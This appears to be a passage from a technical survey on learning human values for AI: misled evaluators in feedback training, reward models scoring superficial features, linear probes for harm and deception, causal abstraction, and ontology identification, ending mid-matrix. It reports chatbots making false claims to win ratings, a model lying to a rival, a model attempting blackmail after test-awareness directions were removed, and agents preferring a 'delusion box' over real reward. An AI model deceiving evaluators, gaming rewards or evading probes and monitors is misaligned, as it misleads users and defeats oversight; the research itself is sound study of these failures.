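A network with two activations shows why this could work. Suppose the first activation equals vulnerability plus validity, and the second equals validity alone. Ψ recovers vulnerability by subtracting the second from the first. Since the evaluator's weights are −10 for vulnerability and 3 for validity, the fitted weights for the activations are −10 and 13. When the evaluator has missed the vulnerability in a valid piece of code, the adapted version should also fail to detect it and produce (1, 1), which gives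 the evaluator's rating of 3. The original network detects it and produces (2, 1), which gives the correct value of −7. The developers can calculate this value from the fitted weights without finding Ψ.

The proposal relies on three assumptions, all of which Lang and Forré discuss. One is that an exact linear translation exists. There is evidence that activations represent many human concepts linearly, but an exact translation requires more than that. If the evaluator cares whether a mathematical claim is true, the activations must determine the answer, even for the Riemann hypothesis. Lang and Forré therefore assume a very capable model, which makes sense because they want to supervise such models. But developers would then depend on the model's understanding of harm in the cases where people can't check it.

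Lang and Forré call the assumption about ε̂ the most speculative part of their proposal. One option is to prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator. This may change what the model writes without changing its activations, and they cite work in which activations predict whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. Another option is to use a version of the model from partway through training, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as people. That seems optimistic, because a half-trained network could easily miss things that any person would see and notice others that people overlook.

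The easiest case is when the information is missing from the observation, as with the image of the person on the sofa. Then the same network can serve as both λ̂ and ε̂, and the procedure is almost ordinary training with human feedback, except that the reward model reads only what the evaluator saw. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) addresses a related problem. A reward model that reads only the current observation can't use earlier events, such as whether the person on the sofa had just hit their head. The paper therefore uses a learned model of the environment to compute a belief about the hidden state from the whole history, and fits the reward to that belief. Errors in the learned model carry over to the belief and then to the reward. The belief is also based on the history and the learned model, so it can differ from what a tired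 evaluator thinks.

The remaining assumption is that the observations are varied enough. Any bad feature that can occur in a trajectory must sometimes be visible to the evaluator. Otherwise the feedback does not determine the feature's weight, as with the vulnerability. The method would therefore miss any kind of harm that evaluators never recognise.

Lang and Forré leave the question of whether the proposal works to future experiments. Their theorem only needs Ψ to exist, just as the definition of refinement only needs a suitable simulation to exist. But one can refute a false claim of refinement by running a program and comparing the results. To find out that Ψ doesn't exist, the developers would need trajectories for which they already know λ(ξ), and in the hard cases they don't know it.

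### Evaluators who judge too early

In the clearest recent experiment on misled evaluators, *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers choosing between three products. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features but the customer could not, so a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask. A larger language model played the customer and gave the training feedback. In one condition, it compared conversations immediately after deciding what to buy. In the other, which Liang and colleagues call hindsight, it learned whether the product it chose met the requirement before comparing the conversations.

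They then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Each person talked to one chatbot, decided whether to buy something and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

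| Training feedback | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Customers were about equally happy with both chatbots at first. But the one trained on immediate feedback left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, and its immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. In one conversation it said that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did.

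The training feedback was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real evaluators would have rewarded such claims. The test with real customers is stronger evidence, because the customers themselves gave the false claims good ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After training with feedback, more than 80% of responses got the top rating, an increase of 48%. All four kinds of misleading language it measured also became more frequent in shopping conversations. On questions about politics, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%.

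Hindsight works here because it adds a result that the customer can compare with what they wanted. Liang and colleagues propose generating such results with a world model, since exposing evaluators to real consequences would be costly or unethical. They argue that errors in the simulation do less damage than errors in the customer's expectations, because the chatbot's answer can't influence the simulated outcome. This is a real advantage, but the outcome in their experiment was a table entry for whether a television has 8K resolution. A simulation of a household would also have to specify who was harmed. Otherwise, the evaluator would see a scene and have to judge it themselves, as before.

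### Reward models that score the wrong feature

Even when evaluators judge correctly, a reward model can learn the wrong feature from their choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with responses that isolated one superficial feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Reward models and language models acting as judges preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of all evaluations, and in more than half of those about jargon or vagueness.

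The people in this test didn't share the models' preferences, so mistaken beliefs can't explain the conflict. The training data explain it better. If evaluators prefer thorough answers and thorough answers tend to be long, a reward for thoroughness and a reward for length fit many of the same comparisons. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where style no longer indicates which answer is better.

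The same problem affects data about safety. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a set of human preference data, for superficial features that predict a response's label. In the safety part, the strongest feature was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161 and a precision of 1.00, so practically every response with one had the same label. A reward model could do well on many of these examples by recognising apologies, without representing harm at all. *UNMASK* didn't test whether a particular model does this. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant, but this may only mean that the search could not express the relevant ones.

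Developers can try to remove such shortcuts one by one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model and identified six cues that can make an answer look more complete, professional or credible without improving it. A language model then added these cues to the rejected answers while keeping their content, and the developers trained reward models to keep rejecting them. This improved three reward models' results on two tests of bias. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift training pressure onto another. It collects evidence that reward models typically rely on several correlated features at once, including length, confident wording, agreement with the user and the position of an answer.

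In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to avoid such a list. They assume that two groups of hidden variables generate the text, and that only one group reflects what people intended to reward. Under their assumptions about how the data arise, they prove that the intended variables can be recovered even if nobody has labelled the spurious ones. Like the known Λ and E in the completeness theorem, these assumptions rule out the other explanations that would fit the same choices. The recovered variables are unnamed, so somebody would still have to find out whether one of them stands for harm.

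## Linking value concepts to network activations

Researchers usually train a linear probe to find a concept such as harm in a network's activations. They choose a layer, record its activations for a few hundred inputs that people have labelled "harmful" or "harmless", and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The probe is a candidate abstraction function, with activations as the concrete states and the two labels as the abstract ones.

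### What a probe's accuracy shows

A linear probe gives each activation vector h a score

s(h) = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one per activation, and b is a fixed offset. A high score means "harmful". Researchers often measure a probe's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means that the probe always ranks the two the wrong way round.

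Harmful and harmless requests often use different words, so a probe can score well by detecting vocabulary. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) therefore trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program) and how to kill a person. In four language models, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, so the activations contained information about the requests that this classifier couldn't get from the wording.

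On prompts from other sources, the lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the two labels on inputs like those in the test set. If several properties correlate with the label, accuracy doesn't show which one the probe detects. It also doesn't show whether the network uses that property.

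### Two features that always agree

Suppose a layer has only two activations. h₁ is 1 if harm occurs in the situation and 0 otherwise, and h₂ is 1 if the text mentions harm and 0 otherwise. In the training data the two always agree, so harmless texts produce (0, 0) and harmful texts produce (1, 1). A probe without an offset computes

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

and fits the labels perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1.

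Suppose a user asks how to mix two cleaning products, without mentioning that the fumes are poisonous. The activations are (1, 0), so the probe returns w₁. This is 1 with the weights (1, 0), 0 with (0, 1), and ½ with (½, ½), which is halfway between the two answers. For a question about the plot of a crime novel, which mentions harm although nobody gets hurt, the probe returns w₂, which is 1 − w₁. The training data allow all of these outputs, and more data of the same two types wouldn't change that.

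A training algorithm does select particular weights, usually small ones. Of all pairs that add up to 1, (½, ½) has the smallest sum of squares. But which weights are smallest depends on the scale of the activations. If the network stored a mention of harm as 3 instead of 1, harmful texts would produce (1, 3), and the smallest weights that fit would be (0.1, 0.3). The probe would then give 0.1 to the question about cleaning products and 0.9 to the one about the novel, although neither question has become more or less harmful.

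A real layer leaves much more freedom in choosing the weights. If the layer has 4,096 activations, the 450 prompts of XSTest put at most 450 conditions on 4,096 weights. The weights can therefore change in at least 3,646 independent ways without changing any training prompt's score.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced a similar ambiguity in real language models. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu fitted a probe for the true bit only on conversations with allies. The true bit differs from the answer the model is supposed to give only when it is talking to a rival, so the labels in these conversations fit both.

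A version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards lied to the rival in every test. In these conversations, the probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit, so it almost always ranked the two values the wrong way round. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation, using the same layer, had an AUC of 1.000. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, though perhaps only as a copy of the prompt. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

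In the two-feature example, developers could determine the weights with a single correctly labelled text of type (1, 0). Somebody would have to recognise harm that the text doesn't mention, much as an evaluator had to recognise a vulnerability before Lang and Forré's method could determine its weight. They would also have to suspect that the probe was confusing harm with the mention of harm.

### Probes for harm and honesty on new data

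Probes for harm often do well on standard benchmarks but less well on data from other sources. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. (The F1 score combines the share of harmful texts that the probe flags with the share of flagged texts that are harmful.) *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests had learned superficial patterns and failed on data from other sources. But when asked directly whether prompts were harmful, the probed models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on two harmless and two malicious datasets. This suggests that the models could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and that the probes had learned to detect something else.

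Harm may also be too varied for a single probe. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses a separate probe for each kind of harm and takes the highest score. On 100 harmful prompts from a new source, this method worked well in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was much less accurate for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, where it tended to classify harmful prompts as safe.

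Researchers have to get a model to lie before they can train a probe to detect lying from its activations, and the probe may learn to detect the method they used to elicit the lies. In *Rift* (2026), a small language model gave honest and false answers about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on one subject detected lies in the other two with an AUC of 1.000. But the lies all followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template.

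*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates what is true from what the user expects to hear. It prompts the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects a false statement. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but they did poorly on these statements and on lies that flatter the user.

Some of the confusions in probes are easy to fix by adding training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) describes deception probes that had an AUC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but became unreliable when the data changed. After Kumar added examples in different styles to the training data, the average AUC on styles not in that data was about 0.98. The new examples can keep their old labels because a deceptive answer is still deceptive when rewritten in another style. Texts with unmentioned harm, however, need new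 judgements about how to label them.

A probe may also be labeled with the wrong concept. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers often present a probe as a deception detector when they have effectively trained it to detect lies. Lying and deception differ, since an actor says false things without deceiving anybody and a true statement can mislead.

One proposal is to look for the persona a model is adopting rather than for individual lies. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that personas carry behaviours from one situation to another, so probes for personas may work in more situations. But researchers would still have to use examples that somebody considers dishonest to find the direction for a dishonest persona.

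### Changing the activations

Suppose the network in the two-feature example ignores h₁ and refuses a request if h₂ is 1. A probe with the weights (1, 0) detects harm perfectly, but the network's behaviour doesn't depend on what the probe detects. Researchers can find this out by changing one activation and letting the rest of the network run. Setting h₁ to 1 has no effect, whereas setting h₂ to 1 makes the network refuse.

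Causal abstraction uses such interventions to test whether a network implements a given abstract model. In an example from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the network should continue with "Juana". The abstract model has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name.

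To connect the two, researchers choose an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and reserve some of these coordinates for the variable. They then run the network on another sentence, in which the person named first is the giver, and copy the values of the reserved coordinates into the run on the mango sentence. The same change in the abstract model turns "Juana" into "Kristi". The test succeeds if the network also switches to "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests that succeed.

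This is the counterpart of Hoare's commuting square. Let τ translate the network's states into those of the abstract model, and let i be a change to the activations that corresponds to a change j in the abstract model. In simplified notation, the condition is

τ(N(h, i)) = A(τ(h), j)

where N changes the activations h and runs the rest of the network, and A does the same for the abstract model. The test also has something like an initialisation and a finalisation, because both sides receive the same sentence and both deliver a name.

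The abstract model for the mango sentence is only two lines long, but somebody has to supply it. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) shows this with the example of a person who asks a language model to toss a coin. The person expects each side half of the time and decides that the words "Heads" and "Tails" stand for the two sides. For Simmons, whether the language model simulates a coin depends on whether its outputs, translated this way, match what the person expects. Someone with a different model of the coin or a different translation could reach a different verdict.

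Nobody has written such a model for harm, which was also a problem for the household robot. Researchers could instead use the rule "if the request is harmful, refuse", but it doesn't specify what makes a request harmful.

In the two-feature example, suppose researchers assign the variable "harmful" to h₂. Copying h₂ from a harmful training text into a harmless one makes the network refuse, as the abstract model predicts, and copying it the other way makes the network comply. Every such test succeeds, although h₂ records only whether the text mentions harm. The interventions therefore show that refusals depend on h₂, but not that h₂ stands for harm. To notice the mistake, someone has to ask the network the question about cleaning products, know that the answer could hurt people, and see that the network doesn't refuse.

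### Maps that fit any network

The test also depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any limits, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that produce it.
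- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these assumptions reasonable for language models in practice, though the one about outputs can fail in theory.

Because the activations still identify the input, the map can work like an enormous lookup table. It identifies the input sentence, computes the algorithm's variable, and stores the result in the reserved coordinates. After researchers change these coordinates, the reverse map can pick activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map itself therefore carries out the algorithm, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting.

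Such freedom is harmless in data refinement, because the conclusion is only about the program's results. But interpretability researchers want to know how a network arrives at its results, and a map that can do the calculation itself is poor evidence of how the network does it.

The experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested the algorithm for the two names on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest had learned the task. With a non-linear map, the alignment was perfect even for untrained, randomly initialised models. These models violate the assumption that the network solves the task, so the problem also arises where the theorem does not apply. In another task, the network receives two pairs of vectors and must output "true" if the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. A non-linear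 map reached over 80% on a random network. But for one of the algorithms they tested on this task, no map did better than about 50%, which they attribute to the maps being too small.

A good result on new data gives some protection against this. The map for the name task did badly when the test sentences contained only names that were not in the training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can use limited data to learn one that also works on other inputs.

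Another answer is to restrict the maps. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to believe the network stores the feature linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no accepted rule for doing so. Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

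Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a theoretical reason to expect linear representations. They assume that hidden concepts generate text and that a text almost determines which concepts produced it. Under some further conditions, a model that predicts the next word perfectly has the representation

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

where x is the text so far, each cᵢ is one possible combination of concepts, and A and b are a fixed matrix and vector. The representation is then approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of these combinations. This would help with harm if harm were one of the hidden concepts. The theorem assumes that such concepts exist but can't show that people's concept of harm is among them. (The hypothesis of natural abstractions would make this more likely.) Restricting the maps also doesn't resolve the two-feature example,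 because all of the competing probes there are already linear.

### Concepts that affect behaviour

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports the most extensive recent experiments on this question. Its method, the Jacobian lens, needs no labelled examples. For each word in a language model's vocabulary, the method finds the direction in the activations that, on average across 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to use that word now or later. Researchers can then list the words whose directions are strongest at any point in a text.

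In one example, a user has taken either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and reports that the pain has gone. For the normal dose, the list includes "safe" and "safely". For the overdose, it includes "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The user hasn't mentioned any danger, so the overdose message resembles the type (1, 0) text that the probes in the two-feature example couldn't classify. It is encouraging that the activations distinguish the two doses, but the list alone doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on these directions.

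Gurnee and colleagues tested this kind of dependence by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replacing the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" was about equally easy to read from the activations in all of these tasks, even though only some of the answers depended on it.

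They also examined how much of an ordinary probe matters for behaviour. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model has to represent the concept of a spider without writing the word. For 90 such questions, they built a probe for the unwritten concept and split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they held the lens part fixed. A probe can therefore be accurate while mostly reading activations that have little influence on the answer.

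The same difference appears with values. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to choose between, for example, better animal welfare and lower food prices, then made it begin an answer with the option it hadn't chosen. The word "BUT" became prominent in the activations, yet in 88% of cases the model still argued for the option it had been made to pick. A monitor could detect something like an objection, but would usually be wrong to predict that the model would act on it.

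There is evidence that a model's honesty depends on the concepts it represents. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty and other principles when interrupted. They then ran two tests without asking it to reflect. In the first, the model had to write a progress summary for 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. In the second, it had secret instructions to deceive the user in 100 role-plays. They had another language model grade the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest), and repeated both tests after removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly".

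| Test | Original model | Original, directions removed | Trained model | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Secret instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the test with the invented bug, removing the directions from the trained model undid most of the improvement, while removing them from the original model changed nothing, so the trained model's honesty depended on them. In the role-plays, removing them undid only part of the improvement. Both results depend on the grader recognising misleading answers.

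Good behaviour can also depend on a different concept from the one researchers have in mind. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed an executive in 180 trials of a test scenario that gave it the opportunity. After the researchers removed activation directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail 13 times. In most of the other trials it refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

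The lens finds directions for single words and lists them without showing how they are related. This limitation matters for harm in particular, because a list with "child", "robot" and "hurt" doesn't show who hurt whom. The abstract state for the household robot was the set of people suffering harm, which a list of words can't supply.

### After further training

Developers often fit a probe to one version of a model and then train the model further. Tsatsos tested how probes for harmful requests perform after developers turn a base model into a chat model or train it on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. If a rotation by an angle θ were the only change, the old probe would keep cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, or 87% for 30°. For the models trained on written reasoning,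 the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation. Across all the new models, the AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

So a probe can still work after a considerable rotation, but the AUC measures only how it ranks the inputs. If further training added 2 to every score, the AUC would stay the same, while a monitor that raised an alarm at a score of 1 might start flagging ordinary requests. Developers would have to check the alarm threshold even if the direction still ranked the inputs well.

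Other kinds of training may do more damage. Jayabahu cites results by Taufeeque and others in which deception probes averaged an AUC of 0.376 on new kinds of data after reinforcement learning, even though the training had never optimised against the probes. Jayabahu's own experiments show that a score below 0.5 is hard to interpret, because it can mean either that the model no longer represents the truth or that the probe was measuring something else from the start.

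Fitting a new probe after every change can introduce errors. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. In conversations with rivals, the new probes fitted for each prompt had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one old probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the old one 0.986, although both were perfect on conversations with allies. Someone who saw only the new probes' scores might have thought that the prompts had reversed the representation of truth.

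The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose further training changes h₁ in the two-feature example from "harm occurs" to "harm occurs and an evaluator would notice it". h₁ keeps its old value on every text where an evaluator would notice the harm. An old probe and a new one would both pass a test made only of such texts, and both would miss the harm that evaluators overlook. A programmer who changes a data structure knows that the abstraction function needs revision, but developers who train a network further may not know that a feature has changed. They therefore have to test the old function again, on cases that separate harm from whatever the new training rewarded.

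## Ontology identification in an agent that changes its world-model

Further training can change what a network's features represent while developers keep using an old probe. An agent that learns on its own could even replace its whole world-model with a better one. If its goal refers to things in the old model, the agent can't pursue that goal until it is translated into the new model's terms. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what corresponds to a human concept in reality, or in a world-model that nobody wrote in human terms.

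### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's diamond maximizer is an imaginary agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. People disagree about harm, but the amount of diamond seems to be exactly definable as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, runs on hardware that nothing outside can alter, and meets no other agents like itself. So any remaining difficulty can't come from vague values, limited computing power or rivals.

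Designers who write the agent's utility function by hand still don't know what diamonds ultimately consist of (unknown substrate) or where the world-model represents them (unknown representation). They can define a carbon atom by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, but quarks may consist of something physicists haven't discovered.

Either difficulty can occur without the other. A chemist may have a perfect test for diamonds but not know which of the agent's numbers represent them. A world-model may have an entry clearly marked "carbon atom", but if its physics is wrong, nothing in the world may fit that entry.

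For the household robot, we may not know whether harm consists of damaged tissue, pain or frustrated wishes. This is an unknown substrate, a gap on the environment side. We may also not know which of a layer's 4,096 activations to read. That gap is on the activation side, and is called an unknown representation.

### Why AIXI has nothing to attach "diamond" to

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined to study ideal learning and decision-making. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how its actions lead to its observations. Write h for the history of actions and observations so far, and |q| for the length of a program q in bits. As Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, explains, AIXI gives the history the prior probability

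ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|)

where the sum covers every program that outputs the observations in h when it receives the actions in h. A program of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one of 20 bits about one in a million. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, and the reward is part of what it observes. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly.

The formula uses only a program's length, inputs and outputs. Two programs of equal length that make the same predictions get equal weight, even if one contains a recognisable model of a room and the other doesn't. Arbital describes an extreme case in which a program predicts the webcam by simulating a universe where a superintelligent civilisation works out the next bits. To count diamonds with this program, a utility function would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would work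 only if the civilisation had counted the diamonds outside the simulation.

The designers can still give AIXI a goal about its observations, but if they reward it for pictures of diamonds, it can take control of the webcam and show itself pictures. Hibbard reports a more general argument by Ring and Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations. Suppose an agent can get an average reward of 0.9 without the box, or 1 with it if the box exists. Let p be the agent's estimated probability that the box exists. The expected average reward is at least p if the agent uses the box and at most 0.9p + (1 − p) if it doesn't. Using the box is therefore the better choice once p exceeds about 91%, and exploration can push p towards 1.

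*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists. The agent still works only with actions and percepts, so a goal about diamonds would first have to be translated into a goal about what the agent perceives.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

The designers could instead limit the agent to hypotheses that they can read. In Arbital's example, they know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They build AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each atom in a simulation has a number for its type, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it has bonds with. The utility function then fits on one line:

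D(w) = the number of type-6 atoms in w whose list contains exactly four atoms, all of type 6

D works for every universe w that the agent can consider, so there is no unknown representation. But the agent will eventually see the results of quantum experiments, and it can't conclude that carbon atoms have nuclei, because none of its hypotheses contain nuclei. The simplest hypothesis left is probably an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. Under this hypothesis, the diamonds in a jeweller's window are data in a simulation, and D counts none of them. The agent would try to increase the number of diamonds in the universe around the computer, and its behavior would be hard to predict.

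Adding quantum hypotheses doesn't help if D returns zero whenever it finds no type-6 atoms. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure it lives in a quantum universe. Every action has a utility of zero there, so the hypotheses that share the remaining 0.1% determine all its choices. Arbital points out that an agent that assigns no probability to quantum universes behaves the same way as one indifferent to what happens in them.

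We would like the agent to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and to adjust D accordingly. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. The problem can also arise without new physics, because a realistic agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything about quarks. The designers would then have to find the diamonds again in the new representation.

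A comment under the article objects that the problem arises only because the world-model is written by hand. If an agent learned what "programmer" means from its perceptions, its beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its beliefs about physics. That is a fair criticism of AIXI-atomic, which nobody would build. But learning from perceptions has the same problem as the probe that couldn't distinguish harm from the mention of harm, and a new world-model can introduce further unforeseen substitutes for a concept.

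### Finding the target by description

The designers could also let the agent learn its own model in a language they can search. Arbital suggests dynamic Bayesian networks, which describe how the probability of each variable depends on other variables. A search program could look for objects that are made of the right numbers of smaller parts and bound to four similar objects. The designers could rerun it whenever the model changes.

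Hibbard worked out a small case. The environment has three variables, s, r and v, each true or false. The agent can see s and v, or overwrite both readings with values of its own choice, which is its delusion box. Its utility is 1 whenever its guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. The variables change according to

rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁

sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite otherwise

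where xor is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Hibbard argues that after enough training the agent will very probably learn a model with these rules. Its model then has one hidden variable, so the description fits r and nothing else. He also proves that the agent won't use the delusion box, because false readings would make its guesses about r worse.

The method works only if the description fits exactly one variable. Hibbard acknowledges that it might fit none or several, and that the match may change as the agent learns. If a later model had a second hidden variable, the description would no longer determine which one to guess.

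A model could also store "not r" in place of r and make the same predictions, so the observations can't rule it out. An agent using that model would guess the opposite of what the designers wanted. The agent avoids this only because it prefers short models, and storing "not r" requires two extra negations in the rules. For a concept such as harm, the intended representation may not be the shortest.

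### Translating the utility function

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, by de Blanc (2011), proposes a method for automatically translating an agent's goal from an old ontology, O₀, to a new one, O₁. The designers have written a utility function U that gives a number to every state of O₀, but the agent now believes that O₁ describes its environment better. This situation, in which U may be undefined for the states the agent uses, is called an ontological crisis.

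The method searches for a map φ from new states to old ones. The translated utility, U∘φ, applies φ to a new state and then applies the old utility function U to the result. Because φ is stochastic, it can send a new state to several old states with different probabilities, and the translated utility is the probability-weighted average of their utilities. For example, if φ sends a new state to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.3 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.7, the new state is worth 3.

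Both ontologies are finite models with hidden states, and they share the same actions and possible sensor readings. In each ontology, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other under action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. Columns stand for the current state in both matrices, while rows stand for the next state in Tˣ and the reading in A.

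De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from those names, φ should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, φ should match them almost exactly. He therefore adds a second map from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, but ψ is a safer name because the map need not be a true inverse.

The two maps should let each model simulate the other, which is an approximate form of bisimulation. To predict what action x does in the new ontology, translate the current state with φ, apply T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with ψ. The prediction ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The sensor readings A₀φ should likewise be close to A₁, and both requirements also apply in the other direction. The method minimizes

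Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the two matrices. For a column of true probabilities pᵢ and predicted probabilities qᵢ, it is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). If the true result is certain, this reduces to −ln q, where q is the predicted probability of that result. The divergence is then 0 if q is 1, about 0.69 if q is one half, and infinite if q is 0.

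The formula printed in the paper has ψA₀φ where this section has A₀φ, and φA₁ψ where this section has A₁ψ. The printed products are undefined in general. For example, ψ can only multiply a matrix with one row per old state, but A₀φ has one row per sensor reading. The paper's text describes the sensor terms in the form used here.

### A corridor with one cell too many

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left (L) or right (R), and stays where it is if it walks into an end. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, at neither end or at the right end. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). The old ontology is

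```
T₀ᴸ = 1 1 0 0     T₀ᴿ = 0 0 0 0     A₀ = 1 0 0 0
      0 0 1 0           1 0 0 0          0 1 1 0
      0 0 0 1           0 1 0 0          0 0 0 1
      0 0 0 0           0 0 1 1
```

The second column of T₀ᴿ, for example, has its 1 in the third row, because moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells:

```
T₁ᴸ = 1 1 0 0 0   T₁ᴿ = 0 0 0 0 0   A₁ = 1 0 0 0 0
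      0 0 1 0 0         1 0 0 0 0        0 1 1 1 0
      0 0 0 1 0         0 1 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 1
      0 0 0 0 1         0 0 1 0 0
      0 0 0 0 0         0 0 0 1 1
```

No exact match exists. Three moves to the right from the left end reach the right end of the old corridor but not of the new one. De Blanc therefore searched for the best approximate maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs was

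```
φ = 1  0  0      0  0        ψ = 1  0.014  0.001  0
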